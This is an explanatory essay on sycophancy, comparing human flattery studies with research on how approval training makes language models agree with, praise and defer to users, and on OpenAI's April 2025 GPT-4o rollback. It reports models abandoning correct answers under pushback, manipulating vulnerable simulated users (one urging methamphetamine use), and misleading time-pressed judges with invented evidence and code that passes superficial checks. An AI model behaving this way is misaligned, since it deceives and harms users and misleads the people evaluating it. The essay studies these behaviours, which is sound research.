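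Near the end of the trial, the technicians also visited a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect them. The auditors there had reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the technicians found that only 41 percent did. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

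| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particles just under the limit, auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particles just under the limit, technicians' checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, excess of auditors' passing readings over technicians' | 29 points | About 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. But auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the technicians did, so some false reporting remained.

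Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a factory under the new rules. This suggests that the change did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. When Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's reports with the technicians' readings, the difference goes in the same direction but could be due to chance.

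Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower than that of factories under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty factories under the old rules also made the average difference look larger, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

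The trial cannot show how much the change of payer contributed, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much he earned and whether anyone checked his work. They combined these changes on purpose, since each would be easy to get around on its own. Factories that still chose their auditors, for example, could keep choosing lenient ones even if somebody else paid. Higher pay without checks might have given the auditors more money for the same false reports.

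Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before the bonus for accuracy existed, and their figures jumped again when it began. The timing suggests that the bonus added to the effect of the other new rules, though something else could have changed that season. Tentative evidence also indicates that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules if they had recently had a reading checked. Those factories still chose and paid the auditors, so fear of exposure may have made them more honest even though they were just as dependent.

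The auditor tries to please the factory's owner by giving the regulator a false pollution reading, not by praising the owner. The owner presumably knows the factory is not clean and wants only to avoid a penalty, so self-love has little to do with the false reading. The trial therefore supports the part of the claim about gain, but it does not show that the same auditor would give the owner false praise.

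Credit ratings provide a similar comparison without an experiment. Duflo and colleagues describe 2011 research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The two agencies may have differed in other ways, but it is harder to explain why those differences would grow with the amount of business at stake.

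### Managers who want a seat on a board

Surveys of business executives study something closer to ordinary flattery. The chief executive of a large American company often sits on the boards of other companies and can recommend his own managers for seats there. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) asked 1,012 senior managers at such companies how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive on his insight, challenged his opinion or done him a personal favor, and to what extent they expressed more agreement than they felt. For 416 of the managers, the chief executive answered matching questions, and the two accounts agreed closely.

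Over the next two years, managers who ingratiated themselves more with their chief executive were more likely to get a first board seat at a company where he was a director. Westphal and Stern calculate that challenging him one time fewer than average in a year, complimenting him two times more and doing him one extra favor together raised the chance of such a seat by 64 percent. This behavior made no clear difference at companies whose boards he had no connection to, a pattern that greater talent among ingratiating managers would not easily explain. Directors on nominating committees also reported whom the chief executive had recommended, and his recommendations accounted for the effect.

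This shows that a powerful listener's favor can be worth having and that flattery helps to win it. But all the managers depended on a chief executive, so the survey could not compare them with people who did not. Ambitious managers might also flatter more and try harder to get on a board, which makes it difficult to separate dependence from ambition. The most relevant comparison is between managers with different backgrounds. Those with degrees from elite colleges or memberships in exclusive clubs ingratiated themselves less than other managers, and white men did so less than women and ethnic minorities. Westphal and Stern think that managers with these advantages needed the chief executive's favor less. That fits the claim, but people from elite backgrounds may also have learned different manners.

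Character seems to matter as well. Westphal and Stern compared how 226 managers treated the chief executives of two companies, their own and one whose board they sat on two years later. Managers who ingratiated themselves with one chief executive tended to do so with the other (the correlation was 0.42). Aristotle would have expected this consistency from a servile man, but these managers also had something to gain from both chief executives. Westphal and Stern suggest that directors still defer to the chief executives they are supposed to supervise partly because deferential managers are more likely to get board seats.

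A second survey, Westphal and Stern's (2007) *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, covered 760 outside directors, meaning board members who do not work for the company. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) reports that ingratiation toward fellow directors was the strongest predictor of how many more seats they won over two years. A summary titled *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* says that serving on the board of a successful company made little or no difference, and that ingratiation worked less well for women and ethnic minorities than for white men. In the earlier survey, which concerned first seats rather than additional ones, ingratiation had helped women and minorities more. The reward for flattery evidently depends on who is flattering and what they want.

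*Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom* (Stern and Westphal, 2010) used interviews with 42 directors to help identify tactics that a listener is less likely to recognize as flattery. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) reports that executives who used subtle praise and agreement were more likely to win board seats. Plutarch's worry about the flatterer who passes for a friend evidently applies to modern boardrooms too.

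The most successful flatterers may come to believe their own praise. Westphal and Guy Shani studied directors' meetings with influential colleagues in the six months before boards decided on nominations. According to The Psychologist, they expected that directors could make themselves like a colleague more by thinking about what they had in common. According to a University of Michigan account, directors who won seats were more likely to have done this, and their liking and admiration rose sharply just before the meetings. Their colleagues rated them very likable. Johnson had described people who persuade themselves to admire a great man, but these directors seem to have done it when they needed to. If so, asking flatterers whether they believe their praise will not show whether dependence produced it.

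### Two predictions about people

Laboratory experiments that measure flattery as agreement give fairly good support to the prediction that people flatter more when the listener controls their reward. Students and workers moved further toward a supervisor's opinion when he could affect what they received, provided they thought he might reward agreement. The evidence for compliments is weaker, because the board surveys counted them but did not vary dependence, and the experiments that varied dependence mainly measured agreement. Some workers also conformed when they had nothing to gain, so a liking for agreement or a wish to be pleasant explains part of the behavior.

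The other prediction was that flattery should fall when the reward comes from someone else or depends on the truth. Workers conformed less when chance, rather than the listener, decided their pay, even though nobody checked whether their opinions were sincere. In Gujarat, false reports fell sharply when auditors were no longer paid by the factories they audited and also had reason to fear checks. Among auditors whom the factories still paid, those who had recently been checked were more accurate. This suggests that checks can also work alone, but the evidence is tentative and concerns measurements, such as chimney smoke, that a technician can repeat. There is no comparable check on whether a patron's verses deserve praise.

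## Experiments on what approval training does to language models

Researchers could run the equivalent of the Gujarat trial on two copies of a language model by rewarding only one with people's approval, but they have rarely done exactly that. More often they compare saved copies of one model from before and after approval training. This shows when sycophancy appears but not always why, because several things change between copies.

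### Agreement before and after human feedback

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues described an early test, run at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of whether language models tailor their answers to a user's views. An invented user gave a short biography that revealed his views, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The questions had no correct answers, so a model that ignored the biography should have matched the user's view about half the time. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), matched it in more than 90 percent of answers on philosophy and language research, while smaller models matched it much less often.

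The models agreed with the user about as much after no reinforcement learning as after many steps of it. Perez and colleagues thought this might be because the internet is full of discussions between people who share the same views. Later papers describe the result differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, write in one place that RLHF increased agreement in these models and in another that it failed to reduce agreement and sometimes increased it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that it neither added nor removed agreement, which is closest to the original result.

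Wei and colleagues repeated the test at Google with PaLM, a family of base models, and Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, which is training on many existing tasks rewritten as instructions with known answers. PaLM repeated the user's opinion 19.8 percent more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and another 10 percent more often at 540 billion. This may be because larger models are better at working out which option fits the biography.

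Instruction tuning increased the smallest PaLM model's agreement with users' opinions by 26 percent. Flan-PaLM, the tuned version, was not trained on human ratings of its answers, so approval cannot explain this increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data did not teach the model to distinguish a user's opinions from his instructions. A model trained to do what the user says might treat "I agree with this claim" almost as an instruction. Flan-PaLM agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user introduced himself as a professor of mathematics and said he agreed with the claim. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest version rejected such false sums nearly every time.

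In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used tasks that people give chatbots instead of invented survey questions. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. In one test they asked for comments on a poem, an argument or the solution to a math problem, then asked again, adding that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not. Like Plutarch's test, this changes only what the listener says. The assistants were more positive about the same text when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

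The assistants also deferred to users on facts. When the user replied that an answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said he was really not sure, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 percent, while GPT-4 was the least affected. When the user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, one assistant discussed it as Plath's, even though it could identify the poem when asked.

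### What the reward favored

These tests had no untrained assistant for comparison, so Sharma and colleagues also examined the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which reply the crowdworker chose. The statistical model was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

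Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply the crowdworkers preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies also did better. The crowdworkers therefore favored agreement mildly, as one consideration among many. Shapira and colleagues show formally how reinforcement learning could turn a mild preference like this into a large change in behavior.

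Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments. This made the answers less likely to adopt the user's wrong suggestion or repeat the user's mistake about a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to give biased comments and repeat users' mistakes. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

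The researchers also built a second version of the reward by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this version, the highest-scoring answers were consistently less sycophantic. The added exchange resembles Machiavelli's advice that princes let their advisers know the truth would not offend them.

In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues had chosen the false answers from thousands of attempts, which made them far more convincing than ordinary flattery. The result suggests that a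 reward model is least reliable where the error is hardest to spot, much as Prendergast's boss goes wrong when he has only his own opinion to go on.

### The dispute over base models

If base models already agree with the user, approval training can at most strengthen that tendency. An independent researcher doubted Perez and colleagues' finding that they do, because nothing in the prompt indicates to a base model that the assistant should agree. Yao and colleagues recount that he repeated one of the three sets of questions on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy at any size. The base models agreed with the user close to 50 percent of the time, and only some of the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed. Readers suggested that he had worded the prompt and calculated agreement differently, but changing both hardly affected the results. OpenAI's base models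 may really have differed from the ones Perez and colleagues tested, perhaps because they were trained on different text.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of five open models. The researchers inserted misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue suggested. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched 11 times, and the finished version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed the same pattern less strongly. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base version switched more often than the finished one. Its developers had used earlier finished models to filter the training text and write some of it, which may have made the base model behave more like an assistant.

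The Llama figures are counts rather than rates, and they include only questions that a model first answered correctly, so a base model that handled the chat format poorly would have had fewer chances to switch. One cue was a user's suggestion, but most had nothing to do with pleasing anyone, such as distracting facts or worked examples with wrong answers. The finished models followed those too, so some of the apparent deference to the user may be a broader sensitivity to anything in the prompt.

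Yao and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from counting changed answers. That count depends both on how much a claim shifts a model's probabilities and on how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. They measure both in log-odds, here the natural logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities.

Suppose a base model gives the right option a probability of 80 percent and a wrong one 10 percent, so the right option leads by ln(80/10), or about 2.1. If the user says he thinks the wrong option is correct and this reduces the lead by 2.5, the model changes its answer. After further training, the model might give the right option 98 percent and the wrong one 0.5 percent, a lead of about 5.3. The user's remark could now reduce the lead by 4 and the model would still answer correctly. Counting changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic, even though the user's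 opinion now affects it more.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved copies of models from five families. Even before any approval training, every base model shifted toward an option that the prompt claimed was right, and it shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Of all the claims, the user's own insistence moved the models most. But a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the option was correct. Much of the apparent deference in base models is therefore a response to seeing the option's letter in the prompt.

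In three of the families, later training greatly increased how much more weight the models gave to the user's opinion than to a bare mention. It did the same for the professor's opinion, though the professor gives the model no rewards. This looks more like giving greater weight to any credible speaker than favoring the user in particular.

The base models behaved differently once they had answered and the user objected. When the user said only that he didn't think the answer was right, the three base models that could be tested mostly kept it. The finished models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly. When the user also named an alternative, finished models adopted it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly, and most did so almost as readily when they had favored their original answer by a wide margin. An honest speaker who changed his mind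 because of new evidence would presumably resist more when he had been surer.

This explains part of the disagreement. Perez and Wei tested whether a model follows an opinion given with the question, which base models do to some extent. Studies in which the user objects after the model answers tend to find that mainly finished models give in. But Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged.

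### Following a model through its training

Before approval training, a model learns from example answers in what can be called the imitation stage. Many developers then use a preference stage, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely without a separate reward model.

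Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three tests to saved copies of three small models whose developers had published nearly every stage of training. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after the user argued against it. The second was the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, in which 50 percent is neutral. The third covered personal advice and measured how often the model validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's account of the situation.

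| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
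| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in the opinion and advice tests had come earlier. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to reward answers that a program can check. That rise would be surprising if approval were the main source of sycophancy.

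The high base scores in the first test seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers. But the user in this test backed his objections with reasons and citations, so a model might have changed its answer because the argument looked good. Base models also produced a lot of garbled text, which is hard to grade.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguished answers agreeing with the user from those disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. On average, the example answers used in the imitation stage and the preference data produced it about equally. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many examples in the imitation stage, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets all came from that stage. They conclude that developers' choices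 of text may matter more than people's preferences.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in this conclusion. Stronger AI models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the text used in the imitation stage. In the preference data, too, the preferred answers showed more of the sycophantic pattern than the rejected ones in all three families. So the imitation stage may be passing on flattery that people's approval first encouraged in another model.

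Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and found that the preference stage had a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues had found. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, followed by 11 kinds of objection, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before the preference stage and 32 percent afterwards. Yang and colleagues used harder objections, which overturned most of the model's answers even before the preference stage and so left less room for an increase.

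OLMo 3's preference data contained almost nothing that looked like flattery. Only 4 percent of it came from conversations with more than one exchange, and when just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. In half the pairs, a large model wrote one answer, a very small model wrote the other, and the large model's answer always counted as better. But the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 apparently picked up this difference from thousands of their answers on unrelated subjects.

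To check this, Blank and colleagues switched the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better. OLMo 3 then gave in only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after training on the same pairs with the original labels. They also trained 15 versions on answers from different pairs of models, and the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in predicted most of the variation in the result. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much. The official version of Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from many different models, became slightly less sycophantic in the preference stage, as it did in two of Yang and colleagues' tests.

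The reversed labels come close to the experiment described at the start of this section, since the prompts and answers stayed the same and only the choice of winner changed. The results show that a preference stage can cause sycophancy or nearly remove it. However, no person's approval was involved. The rule determined the winners in half of the OLMo 3 data, and an AI judge picked them in most of the rest and in Tülu 3's data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would learn to flatter from listeners who enjoy flattery.

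### Rewards from users and from hurried judges

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from the users who received their answers. Other language models played these users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking travel. Some users gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them, and the trained models learned to give such answers. In one case, a model told a user recovering from addiction that he needed a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week.

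In another version of the experiment, only 2 percent of the users were easy to influence. The model learned to recognize them and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Plutarch thought that a skilled flatterer looked for a man's weak points and encouraged them, and this model did something similar without anyone teaching it to. Standard tests for sycophancy largely missed the change, because detecting it would require testing the model with the kind of user it had learned to treat differently.

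Among training experiments, this one most directly supports the claim that flattery depends on whether the listener controls the reward. The model adjusted its behavior to each listener because particular listeners rewarded it. But Williams and colleagues decided how the vulnerable users would rate that behavior, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward it. Meta's assistant, which learned from real users' heart reactions, showed milder changes.

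Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Judges who wanted correct answers then had only 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, the models convinced the judges more often but did not solve more of the problems. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading task and 18.3 percent on the programming task. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple checks the judges were likely to try.

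The judges had no opinion to confirm and no poem of their own to be praised, so none of this was flattery. It is closer to what the Gujarat auditors did when they reported readings just under the legal limit. In both cases the speaker's reward depended on how the report looked to someone. But approval training does not necessarily make a model more misleading. InstructGPT became more truthful on tasks such as summaries, which its raters could check against the source text.

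Later work supports the narrower reading of these results, that changing which answers win can change a model's behavior a great deal. Blank and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the labels. Studies that follow models through each stage of training weaken the broader reading, making it hard to argue that human approval is the only source of sycophancy or that the preference stage always increases it.

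### Agreement and praise inside the model

All this research mainly measures agreement, but Lucian's scholar earned his dinner largely by praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and praise come from the same process inside a model. They had models answer sums and simple factual questions after the user stated a right or wrong answer, and they added compliments to some of the replies. For each behavior, they averaged the models' internal activity over replies that showed it, subtracted the average over replies that didn't, and treated the difference as that behavior's direction.

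Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the model's early layers, the directions for agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one had a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, so the model's internal activity distinguished the two kinds of agreement even though the wording could look alike. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

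Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each direction to the model's activity as it wrote. Adding the direction for mistaken agreement made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed how often it complimented the user. Adding the one for praise increased compliments and had little effect on agreement with false claims. They found the same separation in several other models. The praise in these tests was rather artificial, since it came from inserted phrases, such as ones calling a question insightful, and the tests did not distinguish deserved compliments from excessive ones.

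Later studies suggest further divisions within sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds. A program that read only the answers could tell them apart 57.8 percent of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from layer 14 onward. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that different misleading cues had different internal directions, even when they affected answers in similar ways.

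*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direction for sycophancy formed within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's training on text, and that adding this early direction could still change the finished model's behavior. A text predictor has to continue the speeches of both flatterers and critics, so it needs some way to represent both, and the direction's presence doesn't mean that the model flattered anyone at that point. Later training could then make either flattery or criticism more common in the assistant's answers.

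Praise and agreement could still have a single root, even though they are separate. A courtier can learn to compliment his king's poems and to accept his king's mistakes as separate skills, yet do both because he needs the king's favor. One reward could likewise strengthen both habits in a model. But because the habits are separate, evidence about one can't stand in for evidence about the other. A developer might train a model to stop endorsing false claims and leave it just as lavish with compliments. The habits could also have different sources, with agreement coming largely from example answers and praise from people's ratings, or the other way around.

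In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured praise on its own, counting it as excessive when it exceeded what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warranted. "Great job" might suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but not an engineer. By this standard, praise was excessive in 12 percent of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 percent from GPT-5.4 and 32.3 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

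Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users too much in 41.9 percent of its answers about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3 percent of those about economics and 0.3 percent of those about chemistry. Praise may be more common where it cannot be checked against an answer key, as Prendergast's model would predict for agreement. But people also compliment one another's moral reflections more than their chemistry, so a model could have learned the same pattern by imitation. Comparing the base model with copies from each later stage of training would help separate these explanations, but the studies that tracked agreement through training did not measure excessive praise.

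## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most experiments on approval training have used paid judges, AI judges or simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on ratings from real users, and withdrew it within days because it flattered them so much. The model was an update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and which was the default model for most ChatGPT users.

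### Four days in April

OpenAI described the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length on May 2. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the model's intelligence and personality had improved. Over the weekend, users complained and posted screenshots of the model's absurd praise. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

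*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *New York Times*, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 (VentureBeat, 2025). CNN (2025) reported a more worrying case, in which a user wrote of stopping medication and going through a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user and honored the journey. OpenAI declined to comment on that conversation (Gerken, BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

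Some of these users were joking or testing the chatbot, and people share the silliest replies, so the screenshots cannot show how common such praise was. They also cannot show whether ChatGPT would have criticized the cafe if the user had called it a terrible idea, which would distinguish flattery from general cheerfulness. OpenAI provided better evidence on this point when it wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions. A cheerful chatbot would not encourage anger, so the model seems to have followed the user's mood.

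### What OpenAI thought had gone wrong

In its short account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the longer one, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards it already combined. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory (what it keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and added more recent data. In its "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial alone, but the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

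A small example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose frank answers score 1 point higher than flattering ones, and two changes to the training each reduce that lead by 0.6. After either change alone, frank answers still lead by 0.4, but after both, flattering answers lead by 0.2. Under the formula for RLHF given earlier, with an optimization strength of 2, training on the original reward would divide the odds of a flattering answer by about 7.4. With one change it would divide them by about 2.2, and with both it would multiply them by about 1.5. Developers who tested the changes one at a time would find that training still discouraged flattery, though less than before, and they would notice even this only if they had a test for flattery.

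OpenAI said that user feedback such as the thumbs ratings can sometimes favor more agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. No published experiment isolates the cause, which would require at least one more copy of the model, trained the same way but without the thumbs ratings. Meta's test with users' hearts came closer, but the researchers measured tone and helpfulness more than agreement.

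The thumbs ratings also cannot easily explain why earlier versions flattered users. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If the reward based on thumbs ratings was new in April, something else had made GG flatter users.

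One possible cause is another kind of user approval. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on the choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o, so engineers kept relying on the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If the report is right, GPT-4o already depended on users' approval, and the April update increased that dependence. With both kinds of approval, the person who asked the question also judged the answer, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture makes flattery worse.

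### The decision to release it

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people use the chatbot. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day if they had used it.

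The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH as well and thought something was off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's behavior tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the impressions of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

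OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it later described.

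OpenAI relied on users' approval both in training the model and in deciding to release it. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the training reward, so it could not correct a mistake in that reward. It was rather as if the factory owners in Gujarat had chosen both their auditors and the technicians who checked the auditors. The test may even have added to the flattery, because picking the best-liked of several candidate models favors whichever one flatters most agreeably, even if the engineers trained them all in the same way.

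It is less clear why users in the trial liked HH when so many people complained about it a few days later. The users who complained most loudly may have had different tastes from those in the trial. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, said that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-filled personality while others found it embarrassing, according to VentureBeat. Compliments may also become tiresome with repetition, which is presumably what OpenAI meant by focusing too much on short-term feedback. But HH also did well on daily returns, so its appeal must have lasted beyond a single answer for at least some people.

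Users' disapproval ended the flattery that their approval had encouraged, which complicates a simple version of the dependence claim. Plutarch would have seen HH as a clumsy flatterer, like the hungry guests whom anybody can recognize. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly wrote that week that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that a later AI would be harder to catch. A version that flattered a little less might have passed the A/B test and caused no complaints, as GG more or less did.

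### Does the company depend on its users?

A user's approval affects a language model only through its training, but the company that trains it can lose subscribers, so some critics trace the flattery to the company's dependence on users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come from consumer technology companies, and in early 2023 he began tracking how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected that frequency of use should not matter, but by April 2025 the number of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

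This does not settle whether OpenAI flattered users because it needed them. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." On that account, OpenAI made a measurement error by treating approval as a sign of quality, and a charity with no subscribers could have done the same. OpenAI's later actions are more informative, because by May 2025 it knew that approval did not always indicate quality.

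At first OpenAI acted against its interest in pleasing people. It promised to test for sycophancy before every release, to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and to give more weight to experts' impressions. Its published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and readier to push back against delusions. By late November they had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and five families had sued over deaths. These cases came from a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, and they do not show how far flattery was to blame, but they gave OpenAI a reason for caution unrelated to pleasing its users.

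Other remedies in OpenAI's April account still relied on users' approval. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several personalities. Satisfaction after a month is probably a better guide than a thumbs-up after one answer, because bad advice has had time to fail. But a vain user could be satisfied with flattery for years, and could choose whichever personality flatters him the way he likes.

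### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and many users objected within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent said it had become part of the user's work, and some did both. One user wrote that they did not care whether the new model was smarter, because plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

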